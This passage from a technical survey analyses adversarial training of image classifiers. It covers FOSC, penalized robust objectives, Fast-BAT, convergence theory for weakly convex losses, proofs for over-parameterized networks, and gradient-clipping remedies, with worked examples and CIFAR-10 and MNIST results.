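An entry of δ̄ contributes nothing to c if the gradient there is zero or if the entry is already at the limit the gradient points toward. For example, let ε = 0.03, δ̄ = (0.03, 0.01) and the gradient be (2, −1). The first entry contributes nothing because it is already at 0.03. The second could still move from 0.01 to −0.03, which would raise the loss by about 0.04, so c = 0.04.

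If g is concave in δ, then Δ ≤ c, because a concave function never rises above its linear approximation. Without concavity, c = 0 shows only that δ̄ is a stationary point. For (θ − δ)² at θ = 0.5, FOSC is zero at the global maximum δ = −1, the lower local maximum δ = 1, and the minimum δ = 0.5. FOSC is also small wherever the input gradient is small, so a vulnerable network can have a low FOSC if its loss is flat around δ̄.

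Wang and colleagues proved that if g is μ-strongly concave in δ, the gradient error is at most L√(c/μ). In the example where the attack stops at 0.5 instead of 0.6, c is 0.05 and this bound is about 0.22. It is looser than the bound of 0.1 from the gap, but it requires only the gradient at δ̄. They then derived a convergence theorem for the whole min-max problem. If every attack reaches an FOSC of at most c, then after T training steps with a suitable learning rate,

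average of E‖∇ρ(θₜ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(KD/T) + 2L²c/μ

Here σ² bounds the variance of the stochastic gradient, K bounds how fast ∇ρ changes with θ, and D is the initial robust risk minus its minimum. The first term goes to zero as training continues, but the second remains because more training does not correct errors in the attack.

The theorem doesn't explain why training works on networks, because it assumes strong concavity over the whole box. Wang and colleagues defend this assumption by citing work on distributionally robust optimization, but the concavity in that work comes from a penalty that their own objective lacks. Their algorithm also stops each attack after a fixed number of steps, whether or not FOSC has reached its target.

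Their experiments were more informative about FOSC as a practical measure. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, attacked the test images and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC. Across the groups, loss rose and accuracy fell almost linearly as FOSC decreased. Among networks trained with different attack step sizes, the most robust had FOSC values more concentrated near zero, although the distributions of attack loss were almost the same. Increasing the attack steps from 10 to 40, with a step size of ε/6, barely changed robustness or FOSC.

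FOSC was lowest early in training, when PGD solved the inner problem most easily. Yet using the one-step attack for the first 20 of 120 epochs improved final robustness. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed dynamic training, which stops the attack on each image once FOSC falls below a target. The target decreases linearly from 0.5 to 0 over most of training.

The table gives accuracies in percent for the wide CIFAR-10 network. The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack uses a loss based on differences between class scores, optimized here with PGD.

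| Training method | Unaltered images | Fast gradient sign | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Dynamic training | 85.0 | 63.5 | 48.7 | 47.3 |

Dynamic training raised accuracy by 2.9 points under PGD but by only half a point under C&W, and lowered it by 2.3 points on unaltered images. On the eight-layer network, it raised accuracy from 66.3% to 72.2% on unaltered images, from 40.0% to 42.4% under PGD and from 36.3% to 37.3% under C&W.

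Using less accurate attacks early in training helped, which does not fit a simple account in which gradient error is the main obstacle. Wang and colleagues suggest that very hard examples at that stage may inhibit the learning of useful features. Solving the inner problem accurately therefore seems to matter more late in training, though the experiments do not separate the effect of better gradients from that of harder training examples.

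Researchers still use FOSC to diagnose training problems. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) studies TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness, and relates FOSC to the directions of the PGD steps. Suppose the input is a single number and the steps are long enough in total to reach the end of the allowed interval. If all the steps point the same way, the attack ends there with an FOSC of zero. A positive value therefore means the attack changed direction, which suggests a rugged loss.

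### Making the inner problem concave

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, by Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi, obtains strong concavity by changing the objective. The adversary may choose any perturbation but pays for its size:

φγ(θ) = max over δ of [ g(θ, δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖² ]

(The paper allows other costs.) Suppose the input gradient of g changes by at most M per unit of distance in δ. Then g can curve upward at a rate of at most M, while the penalty curves downward at rate γ in every direction, so the bracket is (γ − M)-strongly concave if γ > M.

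For (θ − δ)², M is 2. With γ = 4, the bracket equals θ² − 2θδ − δ², its maximizer is δ = −θ, and φγ(θ) = 2θ². The maximizer moves smoothly with θ, whereas under the fixed limit it jumps from one end of the interval to the other at θ = 0. Danskin's theorem gives the slope 2(θ − δ) = 4θ, which is the derivative of 2θ². Gradient ascent converges to the maximizer quickly because the problem is smooth and strongly concave, so the error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

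Sinha and colleagues proved a convergence theorem for approximate maximizers with a loss gap of at most Δ. Like Wang and colleagues' result, its bound has one term that shrinks as the number of training steps grows and another that stays fixed. The fixed term is 2L²Δ/(γ − M), the square of the gradient-error bound above with μ = γ − M.

The penalized loss also limits the ordinary robust loss. For any perturbation whose cost (1/2)‖δ‖² is at most r,

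g(θ, δ) ≤ φγ(θ) + γr

In the example at θ = 0.5, φγ is 0.5. A perturbation of size 0.5 has cost 0.125, so the bound is 0.5 + 4 × 0.125 = 1, which equals the largest loss for |δ| ≤ 0.5. The bound also holds for other radii but is looser. The trainer chooses γ in advance and learns only afterward at which radius the bound is tight.

The main restriction is that γ must exceed M, which depends on the network. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, M is ‖w‖²/4, so doubling the weights quadruples the penalty needed. A larger penalty makes the perturbations smaller, so training gives less robustness. For ReLU networks no finite M exists, so Sinha and colleagues used ELU, a smooth activation, on MNIST. After training, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training examples. Their network classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly, as did networks trained with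 PGD and with the Euclidean version of the fast gradient sign method. Under small PGD attacks, it made fewer errors than those networks.

For large perturbations, γ must be small, and the method becomes a heuristic like the others. Sinha and colleagues report that it then does worse than competing methods. So the guarantee covers small perturbations and smooth networks, whereas PGD training uses a fixed and often larger ε.

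### The derivative of the attack

When an attack stops early, the second term of the chain rule can return. Hold the starting point fixed and let A(θ) be the perturbation that the attack computes. The loss it reaches, a(θ) = g(θ, A(θ)), has the gradient

∇a(θ) = ∇θg(θ, A(θ)) + Jᵀ∇δg(θ, A(θ))

where J is now the derivative of A(θ). At an exact maximizer that varies smoothly with θ, the second term is zero, by the argument behind the envelope theorem. At a perturbation where the loss is still rising, it need not be.

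Suppose the attack on θδ − δ²/2 takes one gradient step of size 0.5 from δ = 0 and returns A(θ) = 0.5θ. With the perturbation frozen, the slope in θ is 0.5θ. The second term adds 0.5 × (θ − 0.5θ) = 0.25θ, so the derivative of a is 0.75θ, while the slope of the robust loss φ is θ. Including the second term brings the gradient closer to the correct value here, but a is still only a lower bound on φ. Training with the gradient of a could also favor networks that lead the attack toward harmless perturbations.

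Standard PGD avoids the term in another way, because its steps use only the signs of the gradient. A small enough change in θ leaves every sign unchanged unless a gradient entry is zero, so A(θ) stays constant and J is zero almost everywhere. The frozen gradient is then the exact gradient of a at almost every θ, even if the attack is poor. The errors appear as jumps in a, where a sign changes and the attack ends at a different point.

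### Fast-BAT

*Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds a training method around the second term. It starts from Fast-AT, which Eric Wong and colleagues introduced in 2020 to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. Fast-AT takes a single sign step, typically of size 1.25ε, from a random starting point. It can lead to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to PGD during training. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, Fast-AT's robust accuracy dropped sharply for ε above 8/255 unless training was stopped early.

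Zhang and colleagues treated training as a bilevel problem. They showed that Fast-AT's attack exactly solves a simplified inner problem, with the loss replaced by a linear function whose slope is the sign of the gradient, minus a quadratic penalty. Their method, Fast-BAT, uses the gradient itself:

δ̄ = Π( z + (1/λ)∇δg(θ, z) )

Here z is a starting perturbation and 1/λ is the step size. Without the sign function, J is no longer zero. Ignoring the curvature of the loss in δ, which they justify by the nearly piecewise linear behaviour of ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues approximate the second term as

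(1/λ) B H ∇δg(θ, δ̄)

B contains the mixed second derivatives of g, which measure how the input gradient changes with the parameters. H keeps the entries for which δ̄ is strictly inside its limits and sets the others to zero, because a small change in θ does not move an entry of δ̄ that the projection holds at its limit.

Zhang and colleagues call the dependence on J a "fingerprint" that distinguishes bilevel training from min-max training. But at an exact maximizer of g, the product involving J is zero, as in the envelope theorem. The correction in Fast-BAT is nonzero because its attack solves a simplified problem.

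The table gives average CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent, over ten runs of an 18-layer network trained and tested at the same ε. All methods used early stopping. Gradient alignment is a penalty added to Fast-AT to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

| Training method | Unaltered, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | Unaltered, ε = 16/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 82.4 | 41.9 | 44.2 | 12.5 |
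| Fast-AT with gradient alignment | 79.7 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 18.0 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.0 | 41.7 | 68.0 | 15.4 |
| Fast-BAT | 80.0 | 45.2 | 68.2 | 18.8 |

Fast-BAT was the most robust at both sizes. It took 61 seconds per epoch, compared with 23 for Fast-AT and 75 for the version with gradient alignment. Zhang and colleagues also report that a suitable weight on the second term helps prevent catastrophic overfitting.

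The comparison in the table doesn't isolate that term, because Fast-BAT also drops the sign function and gets its starting perturbation z from an extra gradient step. The published settings also give the correction only about 1/200 of the weight that the chain rule requires at ε = 8/255. The accompanying convergence proof assumes limits on the gradient's bias, which is the quantity in doubt when an attack on a network stops early.

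Robey and colleagues used the bilevel form again in 2023 with BETA, but to target classification errors rather than to reduce the attack's computation.

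## Does adversarial training still lower the worst-case loss?

Adversarial training can still lower the worst-case loss even though Corollary A.2 is false. A method can approach a minimum even if some of its steps raise the loss, and the known convergence proofs do not use the corollary. Those proofs cover convex losses, smooth networks and a few simplified networks with ReLU or similar activations. For networks used in practice, the evidence that the worst-case loss falls comes from experiments.

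### Steps that raise the loss but shorten the distance

The subgradient method minimizes a convex function by repeatedly stepping against any of its subgradients. Suppose that g is convex in θ, and let v be the gradient at an exact maximizer. Training moves from θ to θ⁺ = θ − ηv. For any other point θ°, expanding the square gives

‖θ⁺ − θ°‖² = ‖θ − θ°‖² − 2η v · (θ − θ°) + η²‖v‖²

Since v is a subgradient of φ, v · (θ − θ°) is at least φ(θ) − φ(θ°). If θ° has a lower robust loss than θ, the middle term therefore reduces the distance in proportion to η, while the last term adds only a multiple of η². The step brings θ closer to θ° whenever

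η < 2(φ(θ) − φ(θ°)) / ‖v‖²

This holds for every tied maximizer, including those whose negative gradient is not a descent direction.

In the two-feature linear classifier example, training started at w = (1, 0), and a step with learning rate 0.5 raised the robust loss from 0.474 to 0.529. The robust loss is lower at (3, 0), about 0.201. The condition above allows any learning rate below about 2.6, so the step had to move w closer to (3, 0). The distance fell from 2 to about 1.92. The table continues the run with the same learning rate and exact maximizers.

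| Steps taken | Weights | Robust loss | Distance to (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.474 | 2.00 |
| 1 | (1.094, 0.208) | 0.529 | 1.92 |
| 2 | (1.197, 0.023) | 0.445 | 1.80 |
| 3 | (1.287, −0.139) | 0.478 | 1.72 |
| 4 | (1.382, 0.070) | 0.428 | 1.62 |

The second weight keeps crossing zero, where the worst perturbation switches sides, and the loss goes up and down with it. Meanwhile the first weight grows on every step. (The robust loss in this example has no minimizer, because increasing the first weight always lowers it further. The argument only needs a better point.)

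Adding up the inequality over T steps gives a bound on the average robust loss along the way. The squared distance starts at some D² and cannot fall below zero, so if no gradient is longer than G,

average of φ(θₜ) ≤ φ(θ°) + D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

With η = D/(G√T), the last two terms sum to DG/√T. Reducing the excess loss tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many steps. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions*, recall that no method can improve on this rate for convex problems without stronger assumptions.

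If the learning rate stays fixed, the term ηG²/2 does not shrink, however long training runs. For example, if we minimize |θ| in steps of 0.1 starting from θ = 0.05, θ jumps between 0.05 and −0.05 forever, and the loss stays at 0.05, which is exactly ηG²/2. This is one reason to reduce the learning rate during training.

### Weakly convex losses

A neural network's loss is not convex in θ, but if the network is smooth, its robust loss is weakly convex, which supports a similar argument. A function f is K-weakly convex if f(θ) + (K/2)‖θ‖² is convex. This means f may curve downward, but only by an amount that adding a fixed quadratic can cancel. For example, −θ² is 2-weakly convex, but −|θ| is not weakly convex for any K because no quadratic can remove its roof-shaped kink.

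Suppose the gradient ∇θg changes by at most K per unit of distance in θ, for every δ. Then g(θ, δ) + (K/2)‖θ‖² is convex in θ for each δ. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so φ(θ) + (K/2)‖θ‖² is convex, which means φ is K-weakly convex. Any kinks that taking the maximum creates in φ are therefore valley-shaped.

The gradient v at any exact maximizer then satisfies a weaker version of the subgradient inequality:

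φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) + v · (θ′ − θ) − (K/2)‖θ′ − θ‖² for every θ′

We also need a way to measure progress. In convex problems we can compare the loss with its minimum, but training on a nonconvex loss may never get near the global minimum. For smooth nonconvex problems, researchers instead show that the gradient becomes small. This doesn't work when the loss has kinks, because the gradient may not shrink near a minimum. For example, the gradient of |θ| has length 1 at every nonzero θ, however close θ is to the minimum.

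Davis and Drusvyatskiy get around the difficulty with the Moreau envelope, a smoothed copy of the function:

φ_λ(θ) = min over θ′ of [ φ(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖²/(2λ) ]

Here λ > 0 controls the amount of smoothing. The envelope at θ is the smallest value, over all points θ̂, of the loss at θ̂ plus a penalty for its distance from θ. If φ is K-weakly convex and λ < 1/K, exactly one θ̂ attains this value, and the envelope is differentiable with gradient (θ − θ̂)/λ. The envelope of |θ| is θ²/(2λ) when |θ| ≤ λ and |θ| − λ/2 farther out. With λ = 0.1, its slope at θ = 0.001 is 0.01, and this small slope correctly indicates that the minimum is close.

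A point is stationary if φ has no negative directional derivative there. If the envelope's gradient at θ is small, then θ is near a point θ̂ that is almost stationary. The distance from θ to θ̂ is λ times the norm of that gradient, and φ has a subgradient at θ̂ whose norm is at most that gradient's norm. The loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ.

### Why the envelope falls

The proof repeats the convex argument with θ̂ in place of θ°. Set λ = 1/(2K), so that the penalty is K‖θ′ − θ‖². After a step to θ⁺ = θ − ηv, the old θ̂ is still available as a candidate, so

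φ_λ(θ⁺) ≤ φ(θ̂) + K‖θ̂ − θ⁺‖² = φ_λ(θ) − 2Kη v · (θ − θ̂) + Kη²‖v‖²

The weak subgradient inequality and the fact that θ̂ minimizes the penalized loss together give v · (θ − θ̂) ≥ K‖θ − θ̂‖². Since the envelope's gradient is 2K(θ − θ̂), we obtain

φ_λ(θ⁺) ≤ φ_λ(θ) − (η/2)‖∇φ_λ(θ)‖² + Kη²‖v‖²

So a short enough step lowers the envelope unless θ is already close to a stationary point, even if the step raises φ. As in the convex case, this holds whichever of several tied maximizers is used to compute v.

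The result also holds on average when the trainer estimates v from random batches. Let D now be the difference between the starting value of the envelope and the minimum of φ, and let G² bound the average squared length of the estimates. After T steps with the best constant step size, a randomly chosen iterate satisfies

E‖∇φ_λ(θ)‖² ≤ 4√(KDG²/T)

The length of the envelope's gradient shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many steps. With K, D and G all equal to 1, reducing it to 0.1 takes 160,000 steps. Researchers already knew that the method approaches stationary points of weakly convex functions, but Davis and Drusvyatskiy were the first to prove how fast. The rate in T is the same as for stochastic gradient descent on a smooth nonconvex function.

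They also argue that the analysis has to account for kinks even if training almost never lands on one. They agree that the sampled functions are often differentiable in practice at every point the method visits. But the gradients still change abruptly between those points, and the method may converge to a kink.

For a deep network, the theorem's bound also requires the weights to stay in a bounded region during training. In a product of weights such as θ₁θ₂x, the gradient with respect to θ₁ grows with θ₂, so no single K or G holds for all parameter values.

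### An attack with a known error

In the paper that defined local minimax points, Jin and colleagues also applied this analysis to min-max training with an imperfect attack. They assume that an "oracle" returns, at every step, a perturbation whose loss is within Δ of the maximum, and that the trainer then takes a gradient step with the perturbation held fixed. The function g must have bounded gradients that change at a bounded rate, but it need not be concave in δ. With the best step size, their bound becomes

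E‖∇φ_λ(θ)‖² ≤ 4√(KDG²/T) + 4KΔ

The additional term arises in the proof because an approximate maximizer weakens the lower bound on v · (θ − θ̂) by Δ. This adds 2KηΔ to the envelope after each step, and dividing by the factor η/2 in front of the squared gradient gives 4KΔ. More training does not reduce this term, because it comes from the attack's error.

The loss θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, illustrates this. With Δ = 0.002, the attack can return a perturbation with the wrong sign only when |θ| is below 0.002. Taking K = 1 makes the extra term 0.008. The envelope's slope near zero is 2θ, so under the theorem, training can end with |θ| up to about 0.045. The wrong signs do limited damage because they occur only close to the minimum.

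The theorem gives no useful bound when Δ is large. If the gradients of φ have length at most G, so do the gradients of the envelope, so the bound adds nothing once 4KΔ reaches G². Nobody knows K or Δ for a typical network under PGD. Wang and colleagues' theorem replaces Δ with FOSC, which a trainer can compute, but it requires the loss to be strongly concave in the perturbation.

Jin and colleagues contrast their oracle procedure with gradient descent ascent, which updates θ and δ together by one small step each and can cycle without converging. Adversarial training is closer to the oracle procedure because it runs a new attack before each update, but no one can guarantee how close PGD comes to the maximum.

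### Stationary points need not be robust

Even with exact attacks, these theorems only show that training nears a stationary point, which may have a high robust loss. For example, if g(θ, δ) = δ(θ² − 1) with δ between −1 and 1, the robust loss is |θ² − 1|, a function Davis and Drusvyatskiy use to illustrate their method. At θ = 0, the only maximizer is δ = −1 and the gradient there is zero, so θ = 0 is stationary. But the loss is 1 there and 0 at θ = ±1. Training stays at 0 if it starts exactly there, and leaves slowly if it starts nearby.

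Neural networks also have such points. One example is a two-layer network with SiLU activations, trained on ten equally common classes with all its weights and biases starting at zero. It gives each class a probability of 1/10 for every image, whatever the adversary does, and the average gradient over the training set is zero. The robust loss is ln 10, about 2.3, which is no better than guessing. Random initialization makes training unlikely to stop there, but the theorem cannot rule out other such points. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, PGD training did produce useless classifiers, small networks that assigned every image to one class.

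### Faster methods for smooth problems

Zhang, Xu and So (2026), in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, give a method for nonconvex min-max problems that updates both variables together and needs at most three gradient evaluations per iteration. It reduces the envelope's gradient to a tolerance τ in a number of evaluations proportional to 1/τ³. The earlier bound for gradient descent ascent with different step sizes for the two players was proportional to 1/τ⁶. Halving τ thus multiplies the number of evaluations by 8 instead of 64. Zhang, Xu and So also prove a matching lower bound for a broad class of gradient methods, so no method in that class can improve on the exponent.

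The result does not cover adversarial training of ReLU networks, because it assumes that the gradient of g exists everywhere and changes at a bounded rate, which fails at ReLU's kink. It also assumes that g is concave in the maximizing variable. This is reasonable in some of the applications the paper lists, where the adversary chooses how much weight to give each training example or group, because the loss is linear in those weights. It generally fails for image perturbations, even if the network is smooth.

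The paper proves a second bound, proportional to 1/τ^(5/2), for reaching a pair (θ, δ) at which neither player can gain to first order. If the loss is not concave in δ, reaching such a pair is weak evidence of robustness, for the same reason that reaching an approximate local equilibrium is.

Pauwels's ridge method does cover ReLU networks, but the theorem requires exact maximizers and gives no rate.

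### Very wide networks

For some ReLU networks there are proofs that training reaches a low loss, not only a stationary point. They rest on a stronger form of the convex argument. If g is convex in θ, then for any perturbation δₜ, whether or not it is a maximizer, the gradient v at that perturbation satisfies

v · (θₜ − θ°) ≥ g(θₜ, δₜ) − g(θ°, δₜ) ≥ g(θₜ, δₜ) − φ(θ°)

Repeating the sum over T steps gives

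average of g(θₜ, δₜ) ≤ φ(θ°) + D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

This result comes from online learning, where an opponent may choose a new loss function in every round. The proof doesn't use Danskin's theorem or assume that the attack is accurate. But the left side is the loss at the perturbations the attack found, while the right side contains the true robust loss at θ°. To bound the robust loss of the trained classifier, we would have to add the attack's average gap to the right side.

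Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, extended the argument to deep ReLU networks. If a network has enough units per layer, small changes to its random initial weights are enough to fit the data, and within that small region the output is nearly linear in the weights. A convex loss function of the output is then nearly convex in the weights. Gao and colleagues keep the first and last layers fixed and, after each step, project the other weights back into a small ball around their starting values. They prove that

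lowest attack loss during training ≤ lowest robust loss in the ball + τ

for any tolerance τ > 0, if the network is wide enough and training runs long enough. The required number of steps grows like 1/τ².

The required width grows as the ninth power of the ball's radius, the sixteenth power of the depth and the seventh power of 1/τ. If the constants in the theorem were all 1, a network with two trained layers would need about 655 billion units per layer for a radius of 1 and τ = 0.1.

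The theorem holds for any attack, even one that returns the image unchanged. With that attack, it describes ordinary training and bounds only the ordinary loss. Gao and colleagues correctly interpret the result to mean that a network trained against PGD withstands PGD, and that a stronger training attack gives a stronger conclusion. The result does not show that the network withstands the worst perturbation.

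The bound is also useful only if the ball contains a robust network. Gao and colleagues show that it does for sufficiently wide two-layer networks, but their proof requires a width exponential in the input dimension, and they describe this part as qualitative guidance. They also prove that robustness requires a richer class of networks. To fit any n training points in d dimensions robustly, the class must have a VC dimension of order nd, while order n log n is enough for ordinary fitting. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way.) This agrees with Mądry and colleagues' finding that training against PGD takes larger networks.

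Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential dependence on dimension for two-layer ReLU networks. They train only the hidden weights and need no projection step. They assume that the training inputs, scaled to length 1, are well separated. If any two inputs are at least s apart and the adversary can move each one by at most r, they define the separation as γ = s(s − 2r). The attack loss then falls below τ at some point during training if the width exceeds a polynomial in d and (n/τ)^(1/γ), where d is the input dimension and n is the number of examples.

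The proof constructs a robust network whose weights are close to their random initial values. It starts with a function that takes a new input x and adds up the training labels, multiplying the label of each training input x_i by q(x_i · x). The polynomial q is close to 1 when x is near x_i and close to 0 otherwise. If the training inputs are far apart, q can have low degree, and a moderately wide ReLU network can reproduce the function with small changes to its initial weights. The online-learning argument then shows that training does about as well as this network.

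The width depends strongly on the separation s. Take n = 50,000, τ = 0.1 and r = 0.05. If s is about 1.22, the typical distance between random inputs in this setting, then γ is about 1.38 and (n/τ)^(1/γ) is about 14,000. If s is 0.3, then γ is 0.06 and (n/τ)^(1/γ) is about 10^95. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues sampled 500 CIFAR-10 images and found that very few had close neighbours in the training set. They point out that one can drop those few and count them as errors.

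Both results describe networks whose weights barely move during training. The robust MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues ended up using only 3 of the 32 filters in their first layer, so their weights had clearly moved far from their random starting values. The theorems show that adversarial training can work on a nonconvex problem, but they probably don't explain why it worked for these networks.

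### Two-layer networks of any width

Mianjy and Arora's *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023) proves a result with no condition on width and few on initialization. The result also covers the attack itself, which the wide-network papers treat as given, and bounds errors on new data as well as on the training set. But it assumes much simpler data, in which a linear classifier separates the two classes with a margin γ larger than the attack radius r. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that nobody needs a neural network for such data, but they ask whether adversarial training of a network succeeds even there.

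The network has one trained hidden layer with the leaky ReLU activation max(au, u), where a is between 0 and 1. Mianjy and Arora change the loss that the attack maximizes. The usual attack maximizes ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the margin, which is positive when the answer is correct. Theirs maximizes −ln(1 + e^z). Both losses increase as z falls, so the same perturbations maximize both, but their slopes differ. At z = 5, the slope is about −0.007 for the usual loss and about −0.993 for the modified one, so the modified attack doesn't stall on examples that the network classifies confidently. In their experiments, the change made no significant difference to the trained networks' test performance.

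They prove that PGD with this loss finds a nearly optimal attack whenever a sufficiently strong one exists, and that training then brings the share of examples with such an attack below any chosen level. The number of training steps grows like 1/(γ − r)². If γ = 1, raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the number of steps by about 25. The bound also contains 1/a², which is infinite for ordinary ReLU, where a = 0.

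The requirement that the attack be sufficiently strong is a serious restriction. Suppose the output weights are ±1/√m for m hidden units, and the margin is normalized by dividing the hidden weights by their overall length. The theorem then counts an example as vulnerable only if some perturbation pushes the margin below −2r(1 − a). A perturbation of length r can change this normalized margin by at most r. If a is below 1/2, a correctly classified example therefore cannot reach the threshold, and the theorem counts only examples that were misclassified before the perturbation. In practice, leaky ReLU often has a = 0.01. Changing the size of the output weights does not help, since it rescales the margin and the threshold equally. The result is strongest for a = 1, when the threshold is zero and the network is linear.

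### Training curves

Mądry and colleagues' main evidence that the outer minimization works is a plot of the cross-entropy at PGD examples during training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss falls steadily on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it also drops sharply whenever they reduce the learning rate, as we would expect if training with a fixed step size settles above the minimum. The randomness of batches has the same effect in ordinary training, so these drops are not specific evidence of kinks. They conclude that they are "successfully solving our original optimization problem".

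The plot supports a weaker conclusion, because PGD gives only a lower bound on the robust loss. A lower bound can fall while the robust loss stays high, as happened when they trained on fast gradient sign examples. Zhong and colleagues report a similar failure for sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels. A network they trained against a one-step sparse attack correctly classified 77.5% of unaltered images and 90.4% of images altered by that attack, but 0.0% of images altered by a stronger combination of sparse attacks.

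PGD training stands out because stronger attacks don't undo its results. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against 40 steps of PGD with ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The table shows its percentage accuracy on test images.

| Test attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8 |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3 |

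Giving the attack fifty times the computation lowers the network's accuracy by less than four points. On CIFAR-10, going from 7 to 20 steps lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and the other settings tested lowered it little further. When PGD was run from 100,000 random starting points, the final losses were also significantly lower on the adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. This is better evidence than the training curve because it uses new images and attacks run long enough to finish, although isolated maxima with higher loss may still exist.

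The training curve has another limit, which is that it shows only the training images. The robust loss on new images can behave differently.

### Gradients during training

Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, compared the gradients in ordinary and adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a smaller network on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and estimated the average length of single-example gradients and their variance across examples. Both were notably higher in adversarial training. When the learning rate was reduced from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 75, both fell significantly in ordinary training, but in adversarial training the length grew and the variance rose drastically.

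High gradient variance slows stochastic gradient descent, because a step that suits the average example may suit few of the individual ones. But the measurements do not show that training fails to converge. Where the average loss has a smooth minimum, only the average gradient has to be zero, and the gradients of individual examples can still be large. If the minimum is at a kink, as with |θ|, even the gradient of the average loss can be large right next to it.

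The theory gives some reason to expect such behaviour, because the gradient of the robust loss can jump when the worst perturbation does. Zhong and colleagues also cite *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) for a theorem that gradients do not vanish in adversarial training. However, both papers give only upper bounds on the jumps, which do not show how often jumps occur in a trained network.

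Dabouei and colleagues propose a remedy, ENGM, that limits the influence of each example. If an example's gradient is longer than a constant c, ENGM shortens it to length c before averaging. They prove a convergence bound that depends on c instead of the variance. Computing a separate gradient for every example raises the time per training iteration from 0.60 seconds with the standard optimizer to 5.06 seconds. But they found that the length of the gradient with respect to the parameters correlates strongly with the length of the gradient with respect to the input, which is quick to compute for a whole batch. An approximate version that uses this correlation takes 0.83 seconds.

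ENGM reportedly consistently improves a wide range of adversarial training methods on three image datasets, even though the average of its shortened gradients can point away from the gradient of the robust risk. If three examples have slopes of 10, −4 and −4, the average is about 0.67. Capping the slopes at c = 5 reduces the 10 to 5 and changes the average to −1. So better robust accuracy does not require following the gradient of the robust risk more exactly.

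### Robust overfitting

Dabouei and colleagues list two major shortcomings of adversarial training. One is robust overfitting, a decline in robust accuracy late in training, which Rice and colleagues described in 2020. The PGD-trained network of Robey and colleagues also showed this decline. The other shortcoming is sensitivity to settings such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training.

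When this happens, the worst-case loss may be falling on the training images while robust accuracy on new images declines. The optimizer is then minimizing the objective as intended, so exact maximizers or better descent directions would not obviously help. Stopping early helps, although it leaves the worst-case training loss higher than it could be. Most of the convergence theorems concern this training loss, so they cannot predict robust overfitting. Dabouei and colleagues report that ENGM reduces robust overfitting, which suggests that the choice of outer optimizer affects both how quickly the training loss falls and how well robustness carries over to new images.

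Robust accuracy also depends heavily on the objective. For sparse attacks on CIFAR-10, Zhong and colleagues report 36.2% for standard adversarial training with a 20-step attack, and 61.7% for training with the same attack method and the TRADES objective. These figures are not comparable with results for ε = 8/255, because sparse attacks use a different perturbation set. In 2025, Zhong and colleagues still described adversarial training and its variants as the most effective way to obtain robust networks. In the procedure they describe, the trainer still generates adversarial examples for each batch and then updates the parameters on them.
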